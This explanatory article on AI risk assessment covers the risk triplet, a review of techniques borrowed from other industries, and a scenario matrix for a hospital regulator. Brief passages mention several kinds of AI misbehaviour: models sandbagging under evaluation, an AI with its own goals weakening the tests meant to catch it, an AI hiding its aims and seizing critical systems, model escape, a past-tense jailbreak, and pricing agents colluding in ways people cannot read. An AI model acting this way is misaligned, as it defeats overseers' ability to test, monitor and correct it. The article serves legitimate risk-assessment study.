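# Scenario analysis, causal mapping and iterative evaluation in AI risk assessment

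## What risk assessment is, and what AI changes about it

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether people should accept it. People in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories have long practised it. More recently, researchers, companies and governments have begun to apply it to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as writing code, answering questions and operating software. Scenario analysis, causal mapping and iterative evaluation are three of the tools they have proposed. In scenario analysis, assessors develop several plausible futures and examine the risks in each. In causal mapping, they diagram which events make others more or less likely. In iterative evaluation, they repeat the assessment on a schedule or after set events, revising the previous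 results each time.

### Risk as an answer to three questions

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis early on appointed a committee to define "risk", and that after four years the committee gave up and left authors to explain their own usage. Kaplan preferred the definition that he and Garrick had published in the society's journal. Their paper, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), splits "what is the risk?" into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen?

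An answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x a measure of the damage. The risk is the whole set of such answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan gave the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% that causes $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and reputational harm. Neither the consequences nor the risk has to be reduced to a single number.

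A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the injury or loss itself. Kaplan and Garrick used the ocean to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk and crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries a small one, though the hazard is the same. They expressed risk schematically as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who does not.

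ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. In identification, assessors find and describe the hazards, the events they could lead to and the consequences. In analysis, they work out causes and estimate the level of risk, which in safety work means likelihood and severity. In evaluation, they compare that estimate with criteria set beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment. The triplet covers identification and analysis, but not the judgement of whether a risk is acceptable.

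Older industries can state that judgement in numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

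### From a test score to a risk

A model evaluation measures a hazard by testing what an AI model can do or tends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This result does not specify a scenario that leads to harm, the probability of that harm or the amount of damage.

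Suppose a developer's model scores the same 77%, and the developer wants to know the risk of releasing it. (The figures that follow are invented.) The developer's assessors name two scenarios for the coming year. In one, criminals use the model to break into a small firm and encrypt its files for ransom. This has a probability of 0.30 and would cause a loss of $200,000. In the other, they use it to shut down a hospital network, which has a probability of 0.002 and would cause a loss of $30 million.

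Multiplying probability by loss gives $60,000 for both scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this shorthand because it makes a rare disaster look the same as a common nuisance, and they preferred to call risk "probability and consequence". Their alternative is a curve that gives, for each size of loss, the chance of losing at least that much. If the two scenarios can't both happen, the chance of losing $200,000 or more is 0.302 and the chance of losing $30 million or more is 0.002. A hospital regulator would care far more about the chance of a $30 million loss than about the average.

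Now suppose the developer gives the model to software companies three months before anyone else, so that they can repair the flaws it finds. The assessors cut their probabilities to 0.10 and 0.0005. The model still scores 77% and the hazard is unchanged, but the risk has fallen by more than half on any measure.

Ziosi and colleagues write that evaluation results alone cannot express risk. Yet developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Thresholds appeal to developers because they can measure a model's ability in their own laboratories before release but cannot measure what attackers will do afterwards. But using ability as a stand-in for risk leaves out who the attackers are and how well the targets defend themselves.

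### What makes AI hard to assess

Part of the difficulty is that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An assessment that was right about the agents in the February report would be of limited use for these later models.

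AI also widens the range of uses that assessors must consider. They can test an aircraft against its intended purpose and known operating envelope, but nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of a general-purpose model. Researchers have slipped harmful requests past a model's safety training by putting them in the past tense. In another study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores stayed close to those of more reliable models on benchmarks that did not cover the use in which the harm occurred.

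The way AI models are built also makes their risks hard to estimate. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions or trillions of numerical parameters, rather than from code that developers write line by line. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, so they cannot offer a failure probability comparable to aviation's one in a billion. Testing is also less reliable because models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use. In experiments, some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

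There are also very few recorded cases of severe harm to count. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the events in them may be the most publicized, which are not necessarily the most probable or the worst. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief, and argued that someone who lacks data has no choice but to use probability. On this view, an assessor can assign a probability to an event that has never happened, but it may still be a poor estimate.

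Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of accidents at American nuclear plants, argued that any list of scenarios is finite, so the dangerous scenario may be one that nobody listed. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category for everything not yet thought of and asking what probability it deserves. We always have at least one piece of evidence, that nothing in the category has occurred so far. This evidence is much stronger for a reactor design with years of operation than for an AI model released last month, so the model's "other" category needs a higher probability.

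Finally, the effects of AI depend on how people and institutions respond to one another. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and governments that regard AI as strategically important face a similar pressure. Attackers adapt to what defenders do. Applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors also rely on a small number of models, so one fault can affect many of them at once. The probability in one row of the table therefore depends on what happens in other rows, and a plain list of triplets does not record these dependencies.

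### The evidence dilemma

Together, these difficulties present governments with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench a rule that does not work or does damage, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks. The report by Bengio and colleagues, the second in a series that followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

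The report gives examples of both. Some rules settled early on an imperfect measure, sorting models by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which makes the training figure a weaker guide to what the model can do. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards without waiting for proof.

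The second case suggests that the dilemma is hardest for decisions that cannot be reversed. A safeguard can be tightened or dropped as evidence comes in, so an early mistake does less harm. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run, it cannot recall them. For such a release, the developer has to rely almost entirely on the assessment made beforehand, even if the evidence is thin.

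Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they note that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to demand more safety testing, disclosure and incident reporting, which should produce evidence faster. They say these measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

### Borrowing from older industries

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI tried to work out which risk assessment methods from other industries would suit companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They focused on catastrophic risks, such as the deaths of millions of people. They started with the techniques catalogued in IEC 31010, an international standard, and added others from finance, aviation,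 nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100.

They then removed techniques that address only the risks to a business, because a catastrophe affects society, and techniques that neglect improbable extremes. They also removed methods for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, since they knew of no routine task at an AI company that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. They removed many methods for hardware reliability for a similar reason. They said assessors should reconsider these last two groups if staff came to oversee dangerous AI systems or if AI became part of critical infrastructure. That condition looks closer to being met now than it did then, as companies routinely monitor deployed models for misuse.

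Of the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett prioritized those that can handle complex interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and shed light on future developments. They emphasized interactions because they expected a catastrophe to come from technical, economic and political factors acting together, which assessors would miss by checking each component separately. They emphasized future developments because AI catastrophes have never happened and most likely will not happen twice, so assessors cannot learn from a series of past cases. They generally preferred qualitative techniques because the probabilities are so hard to estimate, but thought assessors should at least attempt numerical estimates.

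Ten techniques survived.

| Technique | Step | What assessors do | Advice of Koessler and Schuett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Identification | Develop possible futures and examine each for risks | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Identification | Work back from a harm to its causes, category by category | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Identification | Sort known risks into classes and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
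| Causal mapping | Analysis | Draw how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Analysis | Collect and revise expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Analysis | Ask experts how each event would change the odds of the others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Analysis | Chart one event's causes and consequences, with the controls on each side | Recommended |
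| System-theoretic process analysis | Analysis | Search for ways in which a system's controls could fail | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Evaluation | Answer set questions before frequent decisions | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Evaluation | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

The choice rests on an argument about fit, since Koessler and Schuett did not try the techniques on an AI system and compare the results. They acknowledged that all ten together would not be enough without tests of the models themselves, and they did not give their strongest endorsement to scenario analysis or causal mapping.

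### Fault trees, event trees and the position in 2026

Two of the best-known techniques, fault trees and event trees, are missing from the table. A fault tree is a branching diagram that starts from a harm and works back to its causes, while an event tree starts from an event and works forward to its possible outcomes. Kaplan described them as the incoming and outgoing trees of scenarios.

In the invented ransomware case, the event tree begins when a criminal obtains a working attack. If 60% of firms have repaired the flaw, the attack continues at the other 40%. If half of those notice the intrusion in time, 0.4 × 0.5, or 20% of attacks, end in encrypted files. The fault tree starts from the outcome, a hospital network shut down, and works back to its causes. The shutdown requires that the attackers encrypt the records *and* that the backups fail. Encryption requires a way in, through an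 unrepaired flaw *or* a stolen password. If encryption has a probability of 0.02 and backup failure one of 0.1, the probability of both is 0.002.

That multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. A competent attacker deletes the backups first, in which case the true figure could be close to 0.02, ten times higher. The ransom may then pay for better attacks on the next hospital, and a tree cannot represent this feedback. Koessler and Schuett left both techniques out for similar reasons. On their own, the trees reduce a catastrophe to yes-or-no events in linear causal chains.

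In 2023 Koessler and Schuett could find no public sign that the leading companies kept typologies of catastrophic risk. By 2026 Ziosi and colleagues could name several public taxonomies and repositories of AI risks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for risk modelling. A risk model is a causal pathway from hazard to harm with an estimate for each step. Tree-like methods are used again in such models. One approach works forward from an AI model's capabilities and backward from the harms, then adds terms for how society amplifies a risk. Assessors are also more willing to put numbers on the steps than the 2023 review showed, though Ziosi and colleagues caution that a numerical score can create a false sense of precision.

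Ziosi and colleagues list interactions between risks as a problem that is still open, with no scientific consensus on how a risk model should capture them. They also find that the safety practices now emerging at AI companies do not fully match established standards and may even undermine them. Bengio and colleagues include scenario planning among their examples of current methods, along with the fishbone, Delphi and bow tie techniques, and do not mention causal mapping. Their list is only illustrative, but the omission fits a field that agrees interactions are important and has not settled how to study them.

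Analysts use scenario analysis to ask the first question of the triplet, what can happen, about several possible futures instead of one. They use causal mapping to ask what else becomes more or less likely if something happens, a question the triplet leaves out. They use iterative evaluation to check whether the earlier answers still hold, which anyone relying on a one-time certificate has to assume.

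## Scenario analysis: building several possible futures

Military planners, policy analysts and business strategists have worked with scenarios since the 1950s, according to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). In scenario analysis, a scenario is a whole state of the world, which is broader than the single course of events ending in damage that Kaplan and Garrick's triplet uses the word for. Attacks on hospitals might be common in one scenario and rare in another.

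### From a question to a set of early signs

Most versions of the method follow roughly the same order. Assessors begin by choosing a question that someone has to decide and a date to look ahead to. It is easier to work out which parts of the future matter for "Which safeguards should this company have in place two years from now?" than for "How will AI change society?" Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies cover several time horizons, from the next few months to several years.

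Next, the assessors list the driving forces, the trends and events that could change the answer. These typically include the number of companies at the frontier, the supply of chips and relations between the United States and China. The assessors keep the few that are both important and uncertain. A force that matters but looks settled goes into every future as background. For example, the British health department adapted a national set of AI scenarios for its own use and assumed highly capable AI throughout, because it needed to know how the health system would deploy and govern that AI. The Government Office for Science describes this case in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the latest edition of the national set.

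The decision-maker's own options should stay off the list, because they will be tested in each future. The British scenarios leave out any action by the British government for this reason. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, notes that one actor may be able to influence what another must take as given. For example, a developer chooses whether to publish a model's weights, while a hospital regulator can usually only prepare for either outcome.

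Assessors then give each force two or more possible states, such as "chips are scarce" and "chips are plentiful", and form combinations by taking one state from each force. They throw out combinations that contradict themselves but should keep those that are unlikely or unwelcome, because improbable disasters are part of what they are looking for.

For each combination they keep, analysts write a story of how the world gets there from today. They then search the story, usually in a workshop, for risks that this future creates or makes worse. It helps to ask which of today's safeguards would stop working.

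Finally, analysts name early signs that a particular future is coming true. A useful sign appears in only one of the futures, and early enough for someone to act on it. "Models keep improving" is not a useful sign because it would be true in nearly all the futures.

Koessler and Schuett point out that the method gives no guidance on which forces to choose or how to combine them, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. A force that no participant thinks of will be missing from every scenario the group writes.

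### The matrix and the larger table

The simplest way to combine forces is a two-by-two matrix. Assessors take the two most important forces, give each two states, and get four futures. Koessler and Schuett reproduce an energy industry example that combines the government's approach (interventionist or hands-off) with the development of natural gas (favourable or unfavourable). Convergence Analysis uses a larger grid, combining three timelines for AGI (about five years, about 20 years, or no sign of it) with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, which gives nine futures.

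Assessors combine forces because one force can change the effect of another. Someone worried about safety would probably prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and would certainly prefer safety to be easy rather than hard. But Convergence Analysis argues that if safety turns out to be easy, early AGI might be better.

By the same organisation's estimate, people can reason through the combinations by hand for at most four to six forces. For larger problems analysts turn to morphological analysis. They write the forces as the columns of a table, with the possible states of each underneath, and a future is one state picked from every column. Six forces with three states each give

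3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729 futures.

No workshop can discuss 729 stories. But many contradictions are between just two states, so assessors can check pairs of states instead of whole futures. Six forces make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs of forces, and each of these contains 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states:

15 × 9 = 135 pairs to check.

If the assessors decide that two states cannot coexist, they can delete every future that contains both. This removes 81 of the 729 futures, because the other four forces can each be in any of three states. Adding a seventh force would triple the number of futures to 2,187 but add only 54 pairs of states to check.

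Checking pairs does not save work in a small table. For its first set of AI scenarios, made in 2023, the Government Office for Science gave five forces two extreme states each. This made 32 futures but 40 pairs of states, so reading through the futures would have been quicker. Checking pairs is still useful because assessors must give a specific reason for each exclusion. The office tested the outcomes against one another, which left 13 futures, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

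Consistency between two states is often a matter of degree. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of which future human technologies might be detectable from a distance, scored each pair of states from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and eliminated the inconsistent ones. A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, but the researchers made the judgements themselves.

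Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three states are combined. Suppose the states are "AI does most AI research", "chips are scarce" and "dozens of companies compete at the frontier". AI could do most AI research while chips were scarce if a few companies had stockpiled them. Dozens of companies could compete while chips were scarce if the shortage had slowed the leaders and let others catch up. AI could do most AI research while dozens of companies competed if chips were plentiful. All three states together are hard to believe, but checking pairs would not rule them out.

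Assessors catch such cases by writing the story. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) contains a similar warning about cross-impact balance, a related technique in which analysts look for combinations where each force is in the state that the others favour most. A combination can pass that test and still be hard to justify as a story.

### A worked example: open models and automated research

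Suppose a national regulator has to protect hospitals and other essential services from harm involving AI, and is planning its rules and budget for the next three years. It picks two driving forces.

One uncertainty is how soon the public can download a model as good as the best closed model, which people can use only through its developer. The Government Office for Science cites a 2025 estimate that puts this lag at about three months. The regulator considers an "open" future in which the lag stays under six months and a "closed" one in which it grows to 18 months or more.

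The other force is how fast AI automates AI research. In the "slow" future, AI systems help, but people set the pace. In the "fast" future, AI systems do more than half of the research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes the halfway mark as a point at which planners should revise any assumption that powerful AI is far off.

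| Future | Risk | Early sign | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, slow | Criminals strip the safeguards from downloaded models and attack hospitals, and no supplier can cut them off | Downloadable models match each new closed model within three months, while gains at the frontier shrink | Pay hospitals to repair flaws and test their backups |
| Closed, slow | A fault or price rise at one supplier hits many hospitals at once | Two suppliers hold most hospital contracts and the lag passes a year | Require a second supplier and a way of working without AI |
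| Closed, fast | A developer relies on AI researchers that people cannot keep up with, and a system with goals of its own weakens the tests meant to catch it | AI does more than half of one developer's research, and its internal models pull far ahead of those it sells | Put inspectors inside the developer and test models before internal use |
| Open, fast | Anyone with enough chips can run a self-improving AI research programme, and no authority can stop them all | A closed model completes AI research projects lasting several weeks by itself, while the lag is still a few months | Decide whether developers may publish the weights of such models, and track large stocks of chips |

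Two of these futures resemble ones in the British set. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows, downloadable models nearly catch up with the leading ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In "Take-Off", AI speeds up AI research, the leading developers stop publishing weights, and the most advanced system hides its aims from its operators while gaining control of critical systems.

In the open, fast future, a government could no longer stop the research, because a pause at the leading companies would leave everyone else free to continue. This risk arises only when models are open and research is fast. If models are open but research is slow, a criminal can misuse a downloaded model but cannot use it to build a much better one, and defenders have time to study it. If research is fast but models are closed, the self-improvement happens inside a few companies, which a government can inspect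 or order to pause. A regulator that studied openness and automation separately would find the misuse and the runaway research, but could easily miss that it was no longer able to stop the research.

None of the five British futures covers this combination of high capability and wide access. The Government Office for Science scores each future from 1 to 5 on capability and on access to models, and none scores above 3 on both. The office expects high capability to go with restricted access, because rapid progress would probably come from large companies with the most computing power and data, which would then control who can use their models. The combination is still possible, since someone could steal the weights, or a government could have them published to undercut a rival's lead. Under the rule that assessors discard only impossible combinations, the regulator should keep this one.

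The forces also affect how the regulator should interpret its measurements. Suppose that the length of the tasks the best closed models can complete doubles every eight months in the slow future and every two months in the fast one, and that open models trail by six months in both. Open models can then handle tasks about 60% as long as the best closed models can in the slow future, but only about 13% as long in the fast one. Even so, if the best closed models start equal in the two futures, the fast future's open models match the slow future's best closed models after eight months and surpass them from then on. The hospital's safety depends more on what an attacker's model can do in absolute terms than on the gap between open and closed models, which matters to companies competing with one another.

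The early sign for the open, fast future refers to a closed model because a sign involving an open one would come too late. Once people have downloaded a model that can do weeks of AI research unaided, its developer has already decided to publish the weights. Watching closed models gives the regulator roughly as much time to act as open models lag behind.

The regulator can make some decisions without knowing which future is coming. Repairing hospital systems, for example, helps in all four. Restricting the publication of weights is valuable mainly in the open, fast future. In the open, slow one, it would shut out researchers who study the models and small firms that adapt them cheaply. The regulator might therefore draft that rule now and bring it into force only when the sign appears. Sarma and colleagues observe that planning for harder futures often produces tools that are also useful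 in easier ones.

### Forecasts, threat models, emergencies and single stories

Forecasters give a probability or a date for a defined event, whereas scenario analysts usually build futures without either and leave probabilities to later stages of the assessment. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly because forecasting has worked poorly for AI. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, predictions about AI progress narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records debated for months without agreeing on the risk of extinction from AI.

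The organisation nonetheless treats the two methods as complements. Few strategies work in every future, so choosing between them eventually requires knowing which futures are more likely. Scenarios show which forecasts would be useful. Sarma and colleagues, of the American research organisation RAND, recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single estimate. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

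The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods and holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, whereas on Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability, an assessor can always state one. This disagreement matters little when assessors are finding risks, but a great deal when they decide which risks to spend money on.

A threat model, such as the invented ransomware attack from the previous section, describes one route to a particular harm. Scenario analysis describes the conditions in which the attack takes place. In the closed, slow future, the model's supplier can notice the attacker and suspend the account. In the open, slow future, there is no account to suspend, so the same attack is more likely and needs different safeguards.

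In a worst-case emergency exercise, participants assume that something has already gone wrong and work out how to respond. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting from a leaked model, a model that "escapes" onto the internet, or tests showing that a model is highly aware of its own situation. They count this as a use of scenario analysis, but it is narrower than the procedure described here because it covers only disasters and does little to identify the conditions that would make them likely. The two methods work well together because a leak would call for a different response in each of the regulator's four futures.

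The best-known AI scenario, "AI 2027", is a single story with two alternative endings. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month account of AI taking over AI research. A long narrative like this can show the order of events and the pressures on each person in far more detail than a table. But the story fixes most of the driving forces from the start, so a reader cannot tell which of its dangers depend on fast automation, which depend on competition between states, and which would arise anyway. Building several futures in which these forces differ lets the reader compare the dangers in each.

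### Scenario exercises on AI

Governments and international bodies have produced several sets of AI scenarios since 2025. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) sets out four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It draws on expert interviews, a research review and projections of past trends. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four, and assigned no probabilities. Their evidence ran to October 2025, and by the end of 2026 AI agents had already surpassed the stalled scenario, in which AI handles tasks that take people hours.

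These futures differ only in the pace of progress, so they cannot reveal a risk that depends on two forces. Hobbs and colleagues partly make up for this by describing two variants of each. In one variant of continued progress, for example, AI remains limited to digital work, and in the other it remains forgetful. The variants still describe only what AI can do, so a risk assessor would have to add who has the models and how well the rest of society defends itself.

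The updated British scenarios vary in AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, displacement of workers, and cooperation between countries. The Government Office for Science separated displacement from adoption after reviewers of the earlier version objected that how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects jobs. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but the office admits that this may not hold, since laws, costs or public distrust could keep very capable systems out of use.

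The office recommends three exercises with the finished futures. Officials can test a policy in all five, work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, or ask what would change after a sudden shock, such as a failure of the safety checks that governments and companies agreed on. The health department extended three of the futures further ahead and made them more extreme, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether these versions were credible and what was missing from them.

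Other scenario sets focus on particular decisions. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) considers how AI advances and talent trends could change work by 2030, mainly for companies deciding on strategy and investment. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. It is for policymakers looking for measures that would work in all five.

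Convergence Analysis built a research programme, *AI Clarity*, around scenario planning. The organisation considers futures in which transformative AI arrives within a decade among the most dangerous, because society would have little time to adapt. Its review of earlier work shows how researchers have struggled with the number of possible combinations of variables. Hua and Belfield, for example, examined how well European Union competition law would work under different paths of AI development. Their five variables gave 486 combinations, so they mostly considered one variable at a time, which meant they could miss effects that depend on several.

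Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables with a total of 47 possible states, giving 15,116,544 futures. They surveyed experts on each variable, then used computer-based morphological analysis to narrow the futures to a manageable four that best matched clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these four are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, and the weakness of those forecasts was one reason to use scenarios. The clusters are unlikely to include a future that no expert expects.

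In computing research, scenarios more often serve other purposes. Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, for papers from 2015 to January 2025. From 555 records, they kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and 20 of those were from 2022 or later.

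Only 10 of the 59 papers aimed primarily to anticipate threats and risks, and four of those were about AI. The largest group, 22 papers, used stories to learn what people need or value. Another 12 helped marginalised groups to imagine technologies of their own, 10 set out to provoke ethical reflection, and five explored reactions to novel technologies. Most of this work differs from the procedure described above, because the researchers show people a short story, or ask them to write one, and study the response. It could still improve a risk assessment by letting a wider range of people suggest driving forces and harms. In all but three of the papers, people other than the authors helped write or judge the scenarios, among them social housing tenants, journalists and people with chronic illnesses.

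*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) constructs two detailed cases, mainly to find harms that could arise when many AI agents interact, even if each agent works as intended. In the first, agents trade electricity for households, groups of households and large suppliers. A favourable weather forecast leads some trading agents to buy, the price rises, other agents follow the trend, and news of the rise attracts still more buyers. In the same case, pricing agents learn that if one raises its price the others will match it, so prices stay high without anyone agreeing to fix them.

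The two patterns can strengthen each other, because a buying rush lets the pricing agents push prices up further, which feeds the rush, so looking at either pattern alone would understate the danger. The parts have some support outside the scenario. The British energy regulator has warned about algorithms colluding in this way, and Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of competing car-charging companies in which pricing agents learned to collude moderately. The step from distorted prices to blackouts depends on a chain of further assumptions, including that agents develop ways of communicating that people cannot interpret.

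In the second case, citizens' agents submit welfare claims and government agents score them for fraud risk. The scores rely on details such as postcode that stand in for ethnicity or income. If agents pass on these judgements and come to expect them of one another, they could create a social ranking that nobody designed and that citizens would find hard to contest. Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents yet, so they extrapolate from simpler systems such as SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection program that was more likely to flag people in neighbourhoods classed as high-risk.

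Each case is a single story, so it shows how a harm could unfold but not which conditions the harm depends on. An assessor could turn the welfare case into a two-by-two matrix by varying whether agencies share scores and whether citizens can appeal to a person. The ranking might then appear in only one of the four futures, and the government could use that result to decide which safeguard to build first.

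## How far scenarios can be trusted

Advocates of scenario analysis claim that it helps people foresee events, widens their thinking and improves their decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. Officials at a workshop might become more open-minded by considering four scenarios that never happen, or they might consider an accurate scenario of the next decade and not change any decisions.

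### Foresight

The best-known success of scenario planning is Shell's. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that the oil company's planners drew up several scenarios in the early 1970s, including one in which producer states restricted the supply of oil. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption. Other companies took notice, and *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said in 1981 that they used scenarios. But Shell had prepared for a shortage without predicting one. Its scenarios also included a future with continued growth and no crisis, and they dealt with oil supply and producers' revenues, not the war that preceded the embargo.

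*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a similar case at the delivery company UPS, whose managers invested in retail shops after considering a future of deregulated, globalised markets. Companies have reason to retell such stories, but little reason to publicise scenarios they spent money on that never happened. A fair test would take every scenario that companies wrote in some past year and count how many came true. The International Electrotechnical Commission cautions in its standard IEC 31010, *Risk management* (2019), that there is little evidence that scenarios come true. Some failures are inevitable, since at most one of four mutually exclusive futures can happen.

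### Likely steps and unlikely stories

The conjunction objection is about how probabilities combine along a story. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A reader who finds each step of a scenario likely may believe the whole scenario, even when it is twice as likely to fail at some step as to come true.

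Assessors need to estimate the probability of each step in a scenario on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. If they estimate each of five steps separately at 80%, they cannot tell how likely the whole scenario is. The steps might share a single cause, such as rapid progress in AI, and happen together or not at all, which would give the scenario an 80% chance. Or they might conflict, so that the five never all occur together.

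Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, yet people often judge the more detailed story more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. "Trading agents start a buying rush, suppliers run short, and a blackout follows" sounds more believable than "Trading agents cause a blackout" because it gives a mechanism, but it is only one of the ways the shorter statement could be true. The electricity case that Darius and colleagues constructed is open to this objection because its blackout depends on a long chain of assumptions.

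Schoemaker, who ran some of the earliest experiments on scenarios, concluded in 1993 that their psychological benefit comes from using one bias to counteract another. Planners tend to be too sure of the future they expect. A vivid story about a different future seems more probable than it is, which makes them less sure. But nothing guarantees that the two errors are the same size. And if planners read only one detailed story, no rival story offsets its effect.

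### Confidence

Overconfidence is a problem in judgements about AI. The researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers questions about AI in 2027 and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. When asked how well the best system would do in a programming contest, readers gave ranges so narrow that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

The evidence that scenarios reduce overconfidence is mixed. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, all with students. In Schoemaker's experiment, which had no control group, MBA students became less sure of their forecasts after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for figures such as profit margins. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology undergraduates who used scenarios were more confident than a control group in their fifty-year forecasts of figures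 such as world population and Chicago's murder rate.

Phadnis and colleagues then studied working experts in workshops at three American transport agencies. The experts, including company executives and government planners, advised on investments such as highways, ports and rail lines over the next 30 years. They answered a questionnaire before the workshop, after a group discussion of one scenario, and after hearing the results from all the scenarios. The researchers assigned each expert's scenario at random and balanced the groups by type of organisation.

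Between the first and last questionnaires, the experts changed 55% of their judgements in one workshop and 69% in another, but these changes largely cancelled out. In the latter, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty.

A single scenario had a clearer effect. When experts changed their minds about investments their group had rated useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. For investments the group had rated wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. The questionnaire asked what the agency should do over the next 30 years, not what it should do if that scenario came true. The experts' advice shifted even though a randomly assigned scenario is no evidence about which future is coming.

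A more charitable explanation is that the discussion taught experts about uses of a port or railway that they hadn't considered. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also had no control group, so some experts might have changed their answers only because they were asked twice. Because the same experts rated the investments in their groups, anyone who had come to like a project for an unrelated reason would have raised both measures.

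Experts were least likely to change their judgements when they were confident. In the second workshop, they changed 37% of the judgements they had been certain about, compared with 71% of all judgements. This is a weakness if scenarios are meant to make overconfident people doubt their judgements.

### Decisions

It is harder to establish whether scenarios improve decisions, because the outcome of a decision is not a reliable measure of its quality. Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but they point out that stronger firms may be more likely to use scenario planning. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how people make decisions rather than the results.

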